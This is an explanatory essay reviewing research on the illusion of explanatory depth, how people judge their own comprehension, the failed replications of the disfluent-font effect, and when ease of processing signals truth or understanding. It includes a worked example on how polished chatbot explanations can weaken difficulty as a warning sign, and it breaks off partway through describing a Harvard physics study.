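A person can remember every sentence of an explanation and still not understand how the parts fit together. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) developed a way to expose this, and called what they found the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrate how well they understand the way something works, and lower their ratings after trying to explain it. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* and to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the procedure ran as follows:

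1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Sample explanations of a crossbow illustrated what low, middling and high ratings meant.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, showing how each step caused the next, and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question about each of these items that required knowledge of its mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
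5. They gave further ratings of their understanding.

Ratings fell after people tried to explain. They fell little or not at all when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films, so people were not just overconfident about everything. A person usually finds out at once whether she can name a capital, but she may know what a zipper looks like and what it does, and mistake this for knowing how the slider joins the teeth.

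People may misunderstand the first rating question. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. For example, someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask, "How does this work?" when she only wants to know which buttons to press. If participants first rate their ability to use a device and later rate their knowledge of its mechanism, some of the drop occurs because they are rating different things. The crossbow training should reduce this ambiguity but may not eliminate it.

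People may also lower their ratings of their own understanding without writing an explanation. Wilson describes an experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2016) in which people only reflected on whether they could explain something. Their ratings fell, but less than those of people who wrote an explanation. In experiments by Meyers and colleagues (2023), copying out someone else's explanation also produced a smaller drop. Trying to explain therefore lowers ratings further, but some of the usual drop comes from thinking about the topic for longer or from giving a second rating.

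Another proposed explanation is regression to the mean. If a person's first rating is unusually high partly by chance, her second will tend to be lower. But unusually low first ratings should rise for the same reason, so regression alone can't easily explain a fall in the average rating unless the experimenters mostly ask people to explain items they rated highly.

According to the *community-of-knowledge* hypothesis, people overrate their own understanding because they do not clearly separate what they know from what others know. Sloman and Rabb (2016) described made-up phenomena to participants, who claimed to understand a phenomenon better when told that scientists had explained it and that the explanation was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI may strengthen this illusion of understanding in the same way.

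### Explaining one thing and doubting another

Newer experiments have found that when people fail to explain one thing, they also doubt their knowledge of other things. If they lowered their ratings because they had run into a particular gap, failing to explain a zipper should make them doubt their knowledge of zippers but not of helicopters.

Wilson asked people to explain six devices and then rate their understanding of twelve, including six they had not explained. Ratings fell more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, though she had expected the opposite. The quality of people's explanations had no detectable effect on how much the drop spread to the unexplained devices. In her second experiment, ratings were still somewhat lower a week later, both for the devices people had explained and for new ones. When people tried to explain devices again in that session, their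 ratings fell by more than they had the first time.

Meyers's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), reports six experiments on the same question. People who tried to explain how a helicopter or a zipper works then claimed to know less about speedometers. Explaining devices also lowered people's claimed knowledge of natural phenomena, such as how snow forms. Meyers found an illusion of understanding for familiar film plots, which Rozenblit and Keil had not, but like them he found none for common procedures. When one experiment included procedures alongside devices, the illusion disappeared altogether.

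Meyers proposes that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while. To support the first effect, he used ChatGPT to score people's explanations. People lowered their ratings of their own knowledge more when their explanation was much worse than their first rating implied, but only for the items they had explained. Wilson and Marsh (2023) had also found larger drops when people felt their explanation was incomplete or when it contained fewer causal links.

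The two effects change the accuracy of people's judgments differently. Suppose a man rates his understanding of ten devices, tries to explain one, and then lowers every rating by a point. If he had been overconfident, his calibration improves. But the order of the ratings stays the same, so his resolution is unchanged, and he has no better idea of which device to read about first. He would have to try explaining the others to find out. A general loss of confidence could also make his judgments less accurate if it spread to things he understands well.

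### Judging one's understanding of a text

Students more often need to judge their understanding of a chapter than of a zipper. In a typical experiment on metacomprehension, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. Gamma measures how consistently they predicted higher scores for the texts they understood better. Dunlosky and Lipko (2007) put the average at about 0.27, which is above chance but not much help in deciding which chapter to reread.

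One reason may be that readers judge their comprehension by how much of the wording they remember. Right after reading, a student can recite a phrase such as "memory cells persist after infection" without being able to say why that matters for a second infection. But a comprehension test usually requires her to connect ideas and draw conclusions from them.

Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) used a delay to make readers rely less on wording. Some students wrote keywords that captured the essence of each text right after reading it, others wrote them after reading all the texts, and a third group wrote none. The students who had waited predicted their test scores most accurately. They also made better choices about what to reread, and did better on a later test as a result. Thiede and Anderson (2003) found a similar advantage for delayed summaries over immediate ones.

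The benefit of writing keywords after a delay resembles the delayed-judgment effect, but the reader has to recall something different. By then she has forgotten much of the exact wording, so she has to reconstruct what the text was about. If she can't, she did not understand the text well. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2008) found that readers also judged their comprehension more accurately if they explained the text to themselves as they read, asking how each part related to the rest. Self-explanation doesn't require a delay, because explaining the connections already depends on the kind of understanding that the test will measure.

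### Tasks after an explainer video

Short videos that explain a topic may be especially likely to leave viewers overconfident. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* points out that a viewer who understands what she sees happening may assume she also understands the mechanism behind it.

In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) tested whether a task after the video would correct this. Their participants were training to be primary school teachers in Germany, and most knew little physics. They watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about four properties of energy, including that it can change form and that its total amount stays the same. They then answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how well they had understood the topic and whether they needed to learn more.

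In the first study, 88 students watched the video and then spent up to 30 minutes on a demanding task, applying the four properties to a car driving uphill and a wind turbine powering a lamp, which were new cases to them. A control group of 96 only watched the video. Before the task, the two groups were equally confident, at about 3.6. Afterwards, the task group's average had fallen to 3.3. Both groups then answered about half the questions correctly on a separate knowledge test.

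The task lowered students' confidence without measurably improving their knowledge of energy. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer regard the lower confidence as more realistic. That is reasonable given the test scores, though a confidence rating of 3.3 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a test score of 49 percent. The questionnaire also changed slightly after the task, because some items about the video no longer applied.

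The evidence is weaker that students' confidence became a better guide to which of them had understood. Confidence correlated with test scores at 0.36 in the task group and 0.21 in the control group, but with groups this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Among students who scored in the lower half on the test, confidence was not reliably related to knowledge in either group. The students who most needed an accurate warning may therefore not have received one, although correlations within half of a group tend to be low anyway.

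The second study added an easier task, in which students named the four properties and explained them again using the video's examples. Confidence fell from 3.70 to 3.53 among students given this task and from 3.57 to 3.21 among those given the demanding one. This fits the idea that difficulty is more informative when it comes from using knowledge in the way one will need to use it. But students could rewatch the video while they worked, so the easier task was not a fair test of recall from memory, since they could look up what they had forgotten.

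About a month later, the students who returned took the tests again. Confidence now correlated with knowledge at 0.50 among the 31 who had done either task, and at 0.03 among the 17 who had only watched the video. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that tasks help people judge themselves more accurately in the long run. However, most participants had dropped out by then, and the control group had started with lower knowledge scores than the others. The students who had only watched the video were also now the least confident group, averaging 2.49 compared with about 3.0 for the others, so any confidence the video had given them had not lasted.

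## Does feeling difficulty make people think harder?

Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007) proposed in *Overcoming Intuition* that difficulty can make people think again even when it has nothing to do with the problem, as when the print is too pale to read comfortably. In their account, people answer many questions by intuition, which is quick and takes little effort, but a feeling of difficulty acts as an alarm that switches them to slower, analytic reasoning. If this *alarm hypothesis* is right, a teacher could get students to think more carefully by making a page harder to read.

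Alter and colleagues reported four experiments in support:

1. Forty Princeton students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three math problems that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. Students who read it in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45 problems on average, and those who read it in ordinary black type solved 1.90.
2. People read a persuasive text under a masthead that was either easy or hard to read. With the hard masthead, they relied less on superficial cues and weighed the arguments more analytically.
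3. People who furrowed their brows, which creates a feeling of effort, relied less on rules of thumb in their judgments.
4. Forty-one Princeton students judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from their premises. They were right 64 percent of the time with hard-to-read print and 43 percent with clear print.

In one of the three math problems, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the reader has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. "100 minutes" comes to mind first because it continues the pattern. A person who doubts that answer can easily work out the right one. Each machine takes 5 minutes to make one widget, so 100 machines working at the same time make 100 widgets in 5 minutes.

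Pale print helps only if a reader finds it hard to read and mistakes this for a sign that the problem is hard. She then has to doubt her first answer, "100 minutes", and use the extra time to look for another rather than to justify the one she has. She also has to be able to find the right answer.

Some evidence suggests that people judge a task to be harder when its instructions are hard to read. Song and Schwarz (2010) describe an experiment in which people read instructions for an exercise routine and estimated that it would take 8.2 minutes when the font was easy to read and 15.1 minutes when it was hard to read. People who consider the Cognitive Reflection Test difficult also tend to score higher on it. This doesn't show that a sense of difficulty improves their answers, because someone who has noticed that the intuitive answer is wrong has good reason to call the problem difficult.

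### Repeating the experiments

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original math experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of them new. Across all 17 studies, people did equally well with hard-to-read and easy-to-read print.

| | Original, clear print | Original, hard print | All 17 studies, clear print | All 17 studies, hard print |
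|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 | 3,657 | 3,710 |
| Solved the bat-and-ball problem | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
| Solved the widget problem | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Solved the lily-pad problem | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Average number solved (of 3) | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The original benefit came entirely from the widget problem, which only 4 of the 20 students with clear print solved. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the clear-print group had done that well, the original difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.36). The students who happened to get clear print were probably unusually bad at this one problem.

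The pooled data make even a small benefit unlikely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, whereas the original difference was 0.55. People did notice the bad print. In the largest study, about 5,200 online participants rated its reading difficulty 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for ordinary print.

One defense of the hypothesis is that extra thought can only help people who are able to solve the problem. Thompson and colleagues had found in two experiments that hard print helped only people of high cognitive ability, and Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley (2013) argued that it might still prompt such people to think harder. To test this, Meyer and colleagues told participants in two of their studies that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With that hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. Before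 the hint, they had averaged 2.46 correct answers with clear print and 2.45 with hard print. Many of them must already have solved all three, which left less room for improvement. But hard print did not help in four experiments at Yale either, where the average was lower (2.09 with hard print and 2.16 with clear print).

Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, gave 310 people both math problems and trick questions that need no math. Hard-to-read print did not help with either, however good people were with numbers. In a second experiment, with 311 people, an instruction to pay attention and reflect substantially improved answers to the trick questions. So people could do better by thinking harder, but hard-to-read print did not make them do so. Sirota and colleagues also updated the pooled estimate for math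 problems to 18 studies and found an effect of −0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03.

The syllogism result has also replicated poorly. The original figures of 64 and 43 percent come from only two of the six syllogisms that students judged, because Alter and colleagues left out the other four as too easy or too hard to show an effect. Meyer and colleagues list one later experiment that found the benefit again and four that did not. The largest test was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published findings across 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, with about half of the samples taking part in each test. Hard-to-read print changed scores by −0.03 standard deviations, compared with +0.64 in the original, according to FORRT's atlas of replications. Neither Klein's group nor Meyer's retested the experiments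 with mastheads and furrowed brows.

Even where hard-to-read print seemed to help, it may have made people more doubtful without making them better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. In Song and Schwarz's 2008 study of this "Moses illusion", more people caught the error when the font was hard to read, but they also gave fewer correct answers to ordinary questions. Meyer and Frederick later failed to reproduce the effect on the Moses question.

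The original claim still influences design advice. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins (2025) found a new *Harvard Business Review* article recommending harder-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools so that people catch more errors. By his count, the 2007 paper had 1,442 citations by November 2025, while two papers that failed to replicate it had 349 and 139.

### More time, same answers

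Hard-to-read print slows people down a little. In four of the studies that Meyer and colleagues pooled, people took 53 seconds on the math problems in hard-to-read print and 50 in clear print. They may have needed the extra three seconds just to read the words. One of Meyer's coauthors measured people's pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, and found no difference in pupil size between the fonts.

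Thompson's group thinks that some of the extra time people spend on hard-to-read problems is real thinking. In their 2013 reply to Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley, *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring*, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues point out that people gave first answers equally fast in both fonts and were slower with the harder font only when they reconsidered. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for reading time. But people did not change their answers more often with the harder font, and they felt no less sure of them. The researchers suggest that hard print creates a vague unease, which leads most people to look for reasons to keep their first answer.

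Alter's group reported that hard-to-read print lowers confidence. But the people who gave those confidence ratings were either doing a different kind of task or had been told not to work out the answers. When Thompson's group asked people who were solving the problems, their confidence was the same whether the print was easy or hard to read.

### Do people remember hard-to-read text better?

Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) claimed that hard-to-read fonts help people learn. They tested this at a high school in Ohio, where students did better with material in harder-to-read fonts, according to The Learning Scientists (2016), a group of psychologists who write about study methods. The students' motivation was about the same with either kind of font, so the benefit did not seem to come from greater interest.

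Yue, Castel and Bjork (2013) warned that results like this might tempt teachers to set slides in an unusual font or even leave a projector slightly out of focus. Their experiments did not reproduce the benefit. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues still thought that such fonts might help memory, citing six studies that had found a benefit and two that had not. But Pieger and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluency as a Desirable Difficulty*, list several further experiments that found no effect and cite a meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues that found no effect on learning from texts.

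Disfluency may still help in narrower conditions. For example, Besken and Mulligan found that people remembered briefly masked words better than intact ones. *Perceptual Disfluency and Recognition Memory*, a manuscript by Geller, cites an experiment in which good spellers remembered more words from a hard-to-read font than poor spellers did. But Geller cautions that hard print may be of limited use to students who expect a test, presumably because they already have a reason to read carefully.

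### A change in judgment without better learning

Difficulty could still improve how people judge their learning, even if it doesn't improve the learning itself. Pieger and colleagues tested this with 65 university students in Germany, who studied two texts of about 930 words on the psychology of motivation. In one text, the researchers replaced most vowels in the nouns, verbs and adjectives with underscores, so students had to fill in the letters mentally. About half began with this text and half with the intact one. After reading each text once, the students predicted what percentage of questions about it they would answer correctly. They could then restudy it for up to 15 minutes.

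| Order | Text | First reading (minutes) | Predicted score | Test score, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gapped text first | Gapped | 7.9 | 51% | 50% |
| Gapped text first | Intact | 5.8 | 52% | 53% |
| Intact text first | Intact | 5.4 | 51% | 55% |
| Intact text first | Gapped | 7.9 | 39% | 49% |

Students who read the intact text first expected to do much worse on the text with missing letters. Those who started with the missing letters expected to do about equally well on both. Pieger and colleagues think the missing letters made students monitor their learning more analytically instead of judging it by ease of reading, and that students continued to do this when they moved on to the intact text.

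A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that a text seemed hard to learn only if students had read an easier one first. Students gave almost the same prediction for whichever text they read first, gapped or intact, which would fit the view that people notice changes in ease more than its absolute level. But this doesn't explain why predictions didn't rise when students went from the gapped text to the intact one. The statistical evidence that order affected predictions is also weak, since a model that included this effect fitted the data only about twice as well as one that left it out.

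The missing letters did not help students learn. Students spent about two minutes longer on their first reading of the gapped text than on that of the intact one, but scored slightly lower on it. The extra work went into spelling and did not require them to think about motivation.

### The feeling of rightness

The alarm hypothesis does not hold for hard-to-read fonts, but people do think longer when an answer comes to them with difficulty. Valerie Thompson proposed in 2009 that the *feeling of rightness* that comes with a first answer influences whether the person thinks any further. Researchers test this by asking people to give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider before giving a final answer.

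Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, report that people spend little time on answers that feel right, as quick ones tend to, and rarely change them. They spend longer reconsidering answers that feel less right and are more likely to change them. In Stewart and colleagues' experiment with syllogisms, the first answers that students later changed had felt less right (3.9 out of 7) than those they kept (5.4). Students spent an average of 20 seconds rethinking the answers they changed and 11 seconds on the others. Slowing the mouse pointer did not affect rethinking time.

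These are mostly correlations, so a hard problem might separately cause slow answers, doubt and long reconsideration. An experiment by Topolinski and Reber (2010) gives better evidence that speed affects confidence. Participants saw a problem, then a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when the solution appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared 150 or 300 milliseconds after. The delay had nothing to do with the quality of the solution, so the feeling can also mislead.

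More thinking does not guarantee a better answer. In Stewart and colleagues' study, students with the normal pointer were right 62.7 percent of the time on their quick first answers and 63.1 percent after reconsidering. Ackerman and Thompson note that in experiments of this kind, people who end up with the right answer often had it from the start.

People may also feel doubt and answer anyway. Someone who writes "100 minutes" for the widget problem may feel sure of it, or she may have some doubt but consider the answer good enough or not care enough to work on it. In experiments by Ackerman (2014), people at first held back answers they were unsure of, but as time passed they accepted answers they were less and less sure of. Some gave answers they thought had only a 20 percent chance of being right, even though they could have said "I don't know".

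### Where the difficulty comes from

Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley argue that hard-to-read print can make an answer come less easily. Thompson and colleagues reply that clear print doesn't bring an answer to mind any faster if the reader has no quick way of reaching one. Their data support this, since first answers came equally fast in both fonts, and the link between a fast answer and a strong feeling of rightness was the same in each.

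Their distinction helps explain why a hard font is a poor warning signal. Suppose the student reads about vaccines in pale grey italics. Every line is hard to read, including the ones she understands, so she can't use the difficulty to identify which part to study again. At most, it might make her less confident about the whole chapter. But when she tries to explain the mechanism and gets stuck after "the body makes antibodies", it is because she doesn't know the next step.

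The font experiments therefore give good reason not to make a task superficially harder in the hope that people will reason better. They don't test whether the difficulty people feel when they don't know something is informative, because the experimenters assigned fonts without regard to what participants knew.

Other experiments suggest that people can sense when they are likely to be wrong. Ackerman and Thompson report that people feel less sure of their answers to problems like the widget problem, which suggest two conflicting answers, than to versions that suggest only one. They also make more mistakes on the conflicting problems. In some experiments, people felt more strongly that they had made an error after a wrong answer than after a right one. The researchers did not let them change their answers, so it is unclear whether this feeling would have led them to think again.

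## When is ease a reliable sign of understanding?

Outside the laboratory, ease and difficulty usually have less arbitrary causes than pale print, which makes a page hard to read whatever the reader knows. People recognize a word quickly because they have met it often, and they recall a fact at once because they have used it before. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) doubt that people would have come to rely on ease so often if it generally misled them. That is a reason to trust ease in the conditions where people learned to use it, but a weaker reason when the conditions change, for example when someone else's skill makes the material feel easy.

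### Ease and familiarity

Suppose someone has heard of both San Diego and San Antonio but does not know their populations, and has to guess which city has more people. If she recognizes "San Diego" a moment sooner, she can guess that it is larger. Psychologists call this rule the *fluency heuristic*. It should work because newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, and people are quicker to recognize names they have seen often.

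To test the rule, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, asked 160 students at the University of Basel whether they recognized the names of US cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires. The researchers then took pairs of names that a student had recognized at noticeably different speeds, at least a tenth of a second apart. They checked whether the faster name also ranked higher, for example in population or revenue. If the rule gives R right answers and W wrong ones, its validity is

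v = R / (R + W).

Speed of recognition was a real but weak cue. Its validity ranged from 0.58 for companies and musicians to 0.66 for cities, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Gamma equals 2v − 1 here, where v is validity, so these figures correspond to gammas of 0.16 and 0.32.

People can use this cue only if they notice the difference in speed. In a second study, about three quarters of the time, students correctly identified which of two names they had recognized sooner. They did better when the difference was large, which was also when the cue was most useful. For cities, the cue's validity was 0.71 for large differences and 0.55 for small ones. In a third study, 80 students in Berlin guessed which of two cities, companies or musicians ranked higher. Depending on the category, 63 to 74 percent of their guesses agreed with the fluency heuristic. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 52 to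 59 percent would have agreed by chance.

Ease is an unreliable cue when people encounter something often for reasons unrelated to the question. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, give the example of causes of death. According to a 1978 study, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the news covered homicide far more. People can sometimes correct for this, but only if they know why something is familiar. Most people have heard of Chernobyl, but because they know it is famous for a nuclear accident, they don't conclude that it is a large city.

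### Ease and truth

People also use ease to judge whether a statement is true. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, participants rated 40 statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". In a later session, they rated 20 of these again along with 20 new ones, and found the repeated statements more believable. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found a similar effect without repetition. Their participants were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the words stood out clearly from the background.

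Unkelbach (2007) argues in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two tend to go together. If so, they should also be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach first showed participants statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours", and varied only the color contrast. One group saw the true statements in easy-to-read colors and the false ones in hard-to-read colors, while another group saw the reverse. When participants then judged unfamiliar statements, the second group was more likely to believe the ones that were *hard* to read. This group also distrusted statements that felt easy because they had seen them before, even though the training had not involved repetition. Later experiments have not always found that what people learn about one kind of ease transfers to another.

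Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to ask whether people are justified in treating ease as a sign of truth:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy. P(easy | true) then equals P(easy), so the two terms cancel in Bayes' theorem, leaving P(true | easy) = P(true). If most of the statements the person has met are true, one that feels easy is probably true as well. Reber and Unkelbach think this condition usually holds, because speakers generally try to tell the truth. A fact also has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should meet the correct height of the Great Pyramid, for example, more often than any particular wrong one.

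This justifies trusting familiar statements in general, but it doesn't help anyone pick out the false ones. If repetition has made a rumor and a fact equally easy to process, people can't use ease to tell them apart. In the terms used for judgments of learning, a person's average confidence may be right while her resolution is no better than chance. Reber and Unkelbach note that false statements may feel harder to process because they fit poorly with what people already know. If so, ease is more useful than their calculation implies.

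One of their reviewers gave an example with the opposite problem. Suppose one in 1,000 statements is true, and a third of the true statements feel easy, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. Finding a statement easy raises the chance that it is true from 0.1 percent to about 25 percent, so the feeling is very informative, but the statement is still probably false.

In five experiments with 712 people, *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) found that people judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false. The difference disappeared when people did not know whether the statements were true. Ease therefore seems to go with what people already believe rather than with truth itself, so it is a poor check on beliefs that may be wrong.

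Even if ease were a reliable sign that a claim is true, it would not be a reliable sign that the reader understands it. The student's book about vaccines was accurate, and she was right to believe it, but she was mistaken in concluding that she could explain it.

### Ease at the right stage

A person might learn to discount one kind of ease and attend to another. Esser and colleagues had people press keys as triangles appeared in different positions on a screen. Unknown to the participants, the positions followed a repeating 12-step sequence. The triangles appeared in a steady rhythm in half the practice blocks, which made the task feel easy, and at irregular intervals in the other half. The participants then had to tell the practiced sequence from new ones.

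The 26 people in the analysis classified 69 percent of sequences correctly with steady timing and 59 percent with irregular timing. The steady rhythm didn't make them more inclined to call a sequence familiar. Esser and colleagues suggest that practice had taught them to expect both rhythms, so they relied on subtler signs, such as how quickly their fingers moved. A steady rhythm would make those signs easier to notice. Similarly, a clearly written chapter might make it easier for a reader to notice that she doesn't follow the argument, because she isn't also struggling with the sentences. But everyone in this experiment practiced with both rhythms, so the results can't show that varied practice made the difference.

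Komar, Buchner and Bell (2026), in *Testing the validity of fluency as a metacognitive cue*, propose a more general rule, that ease is a useful cue when it arises at the stage of processing that determines performance. They tested this by asking participants to remember eight digits in order while ignoring spoken words. Earlier research had shown that changes in sound disrupt this task and that the meaning of the words matters little.

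The researchers made the words easier to process in two ways. In the first experiment, the eight words in a list came either from one category, such as birds, or from eight different categories. In the second, the words either rhymed or did not. About half the participants also listened to the lists beforehand and predicted how distracting they would be.

| What made the words easier | People | Did people expect less distraction? | Digits recalled, easier list | Digits recalled, harder list | Digits recalled, silence |
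|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared category | 621 | Yes | 4.76 | 4.71 | 5.40 |
| Rhyme | 637 | Yes | 4.70 | 4.61 | 5.24 |

In both experiments, people expected the easier lists to distract them less, but only the rhyming words reliably did. A shared category affected people's predictions more than rhyme did, even though it had no detectable effect on their recall.

The difference between the experiments is small, however. Rhyme improved recall by 0.09 digits and a shared category improved it by 0.05, and Komar and colleagues did not test whether the two benefits differed. Their earlier work supports the rule more clearly. In it, people expected speech in their own language to distract them less than foreign speech, but the two disrupted recall about equally.

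A student who will have to explain vaccines to a friend can better judge their understanding by how easily they can explain them than by how easily they can read about them. Ease of recall can also mislead. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, people feel more confident when more information comes to mind, whether or not the information is correct. This confidence is usually a good guide, because people can recall more about subjects they know. But on some hard questions, most people give the same wrong answer, and those who are more confident are less likely to be right.

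### When feeling sure ends the search

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about the satisfaction people feel when an explanation makes sense. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that this feeling is a kind of confidence, which overconfidence and hindsight inflate. Good and bad explanations can both produce it. The ancient physician Galen presumably felt it when he attributed melancholy to black bile, and alchemists felt it too. Trout worries most that people stop looking for an explanation once they have the feeling, whether or not the one they have is correct.

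Trout acknowledges that the feeling of understanding has sometimes accompanied excellent explanations. Darwin, for instance, found natural selection "so satisfactory" as an account of the origin of species. Trout still thinks false experiences of understanding have outnumbered real ones, but he supports this with examples, not a count. Examples of confident mistakes can't establish how reliable the feeling is, because that depends on how often people have it when they understand something and how often they have it when they don't.

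Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, shares Trout's worry but thinks that people can't do without the feeling of clarity. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a quick way to decide that they have thought enough. They continue while they feel confused and stop when things seem clear. Trout would have scientists ignore such feelings and test whether their models make good predictions. Nguyen replies that this suits projects that communities pursue over generations, but that it assumes essentially unlimited resources, which someone deciding how to vote doesn't have.

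Because people use clarity as a signal to stop inquiring, others can exploit it. Nguyen points out that when people understand something, they can easily sort cases, see connections and explain things. A conspiracy theory can make all of this feel easy too, since its followers have a ready explanation for every event. Its inventors also have an advantage over honest teachers, because their explanations don't have to be accurate. Clarity can also mislead people without anyone intending harm. Nguyen compares this to an excellent pastry shop, which makes it harder to eat healthily even though the baker only wants to make good pastries.

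The example of conspiracy theories also shows that trying to explain something can reveal that a person's account is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. The vaccine student discovered a gap because she had nothing to say after "the body makes antibodies". If she had learned a simple but false mechanism, she could have explained it without hesitation.

Defenders and critics of the feeling of understanding partly agree on what understanding involves. The philosopher Henk de Regt disagrees with Trout about whether understanding is an objective property of a person, but according to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, both identify it by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. By that standard, the feeling is reliable to the extent that people who have it can do these things and people who lack it can't.

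### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose half of the people who read a chapter understand it. Of those who understand it, 80 percent find it easy. Of those who don't, 30 percent find it easy anyway. If a reader finds the chapter easy, the chance that she understands it is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73 percent.

Now suppose readers get polished help, perhaps a chatbot's explanation. The same number of people understand the chapter, but 75 percent of those who *don't* understand it now find it easy. The chance becomes

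(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.40 / 0.775 ≈ 52 percent.

A reader who interprets ease as she did before will still put her chance at 73 percent, so she will be overconfident by about 21 points even though the help has not reduced her understanding.

In a third case, readers also learn from the help, so 70 percent of them understand the chapter. A reader who finds the chapter easy then has a 71 percent chance of understanding it, so her old interpretation of ease is nearly right again. The table shows all three cases for 1,000 readers.

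| | No help | Help adds only ease | Help adds ease and understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the chapter | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Understand it and find it easy | 400 | 400 | 560 |
| Don't understand it but find it easy | 150 | 375 | 225 |
| Chance of understanding if it felt easy | 73% | 52% | 71% |
| Chance of understanding if it felt hard | 22% | 44% | 65% |

In the last column, people who find the chapter easy can be well calibrated, but difficulty has lost most of its value as a warning. Readers who find the chapter easy are only slightly more likely to understand it than readers who find it hard, whereas the difference was 51 percentage points before. Fewer people now fail to understand the chapter (300 instead of 500), but more of them get no warning (225 instead of 150). Good teaching can therefore raise understanding while making it harder for people who still don't understand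 to notice.

Readers could in principle learn to interpret ease differently, as Unkelbach's participants did. But those participants practiced on statements they already knew to be true or false, and a reader who never tests herself without help has no comparable examples to learn from.

### Mistaking ease for learning

Students may think they have learned more from a lecture because the lecturer made it easy to follow. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* with two short videos of an instructor using the same script to explain why calico cats are almost always female. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes.

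Students who watched the fluent lecture expected to remember about half of it, and those who watched the halting one expected to remember about a quarter. Both groups recalled about a quarter. The students who watched the halting lecture made more realistic predictions, though they didn't learn more.

In a second experiment, students could study a written script after the video. Those who had seen the fluent instructor did not reliably stop studying sooner, so there was no clear evidence that the lecture affected their study decisions. With longer lectures, the effect on confidence has been inconsistent. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors, Confidence in Learning, and Actual Learning* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016), students who watched a 22-minute lecture rated the fluent instructor more highly but did not, overall, expect to learn more.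 In *Instructor Fluency Leads to Higher Confidence in Learning, but Not Better Learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018), which used a longer lecture, the fluent instructor made students more confident, but they learned no more.

Students in a Harvard physics course felt they had learned more from a polished lecture than from working on problems in small groups, but they scored higher on tests after the group work. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided the students into two groups. For one class, the first group attended the lecture, while the second worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped for the next class, which covered another topic. After each class, the students took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned.

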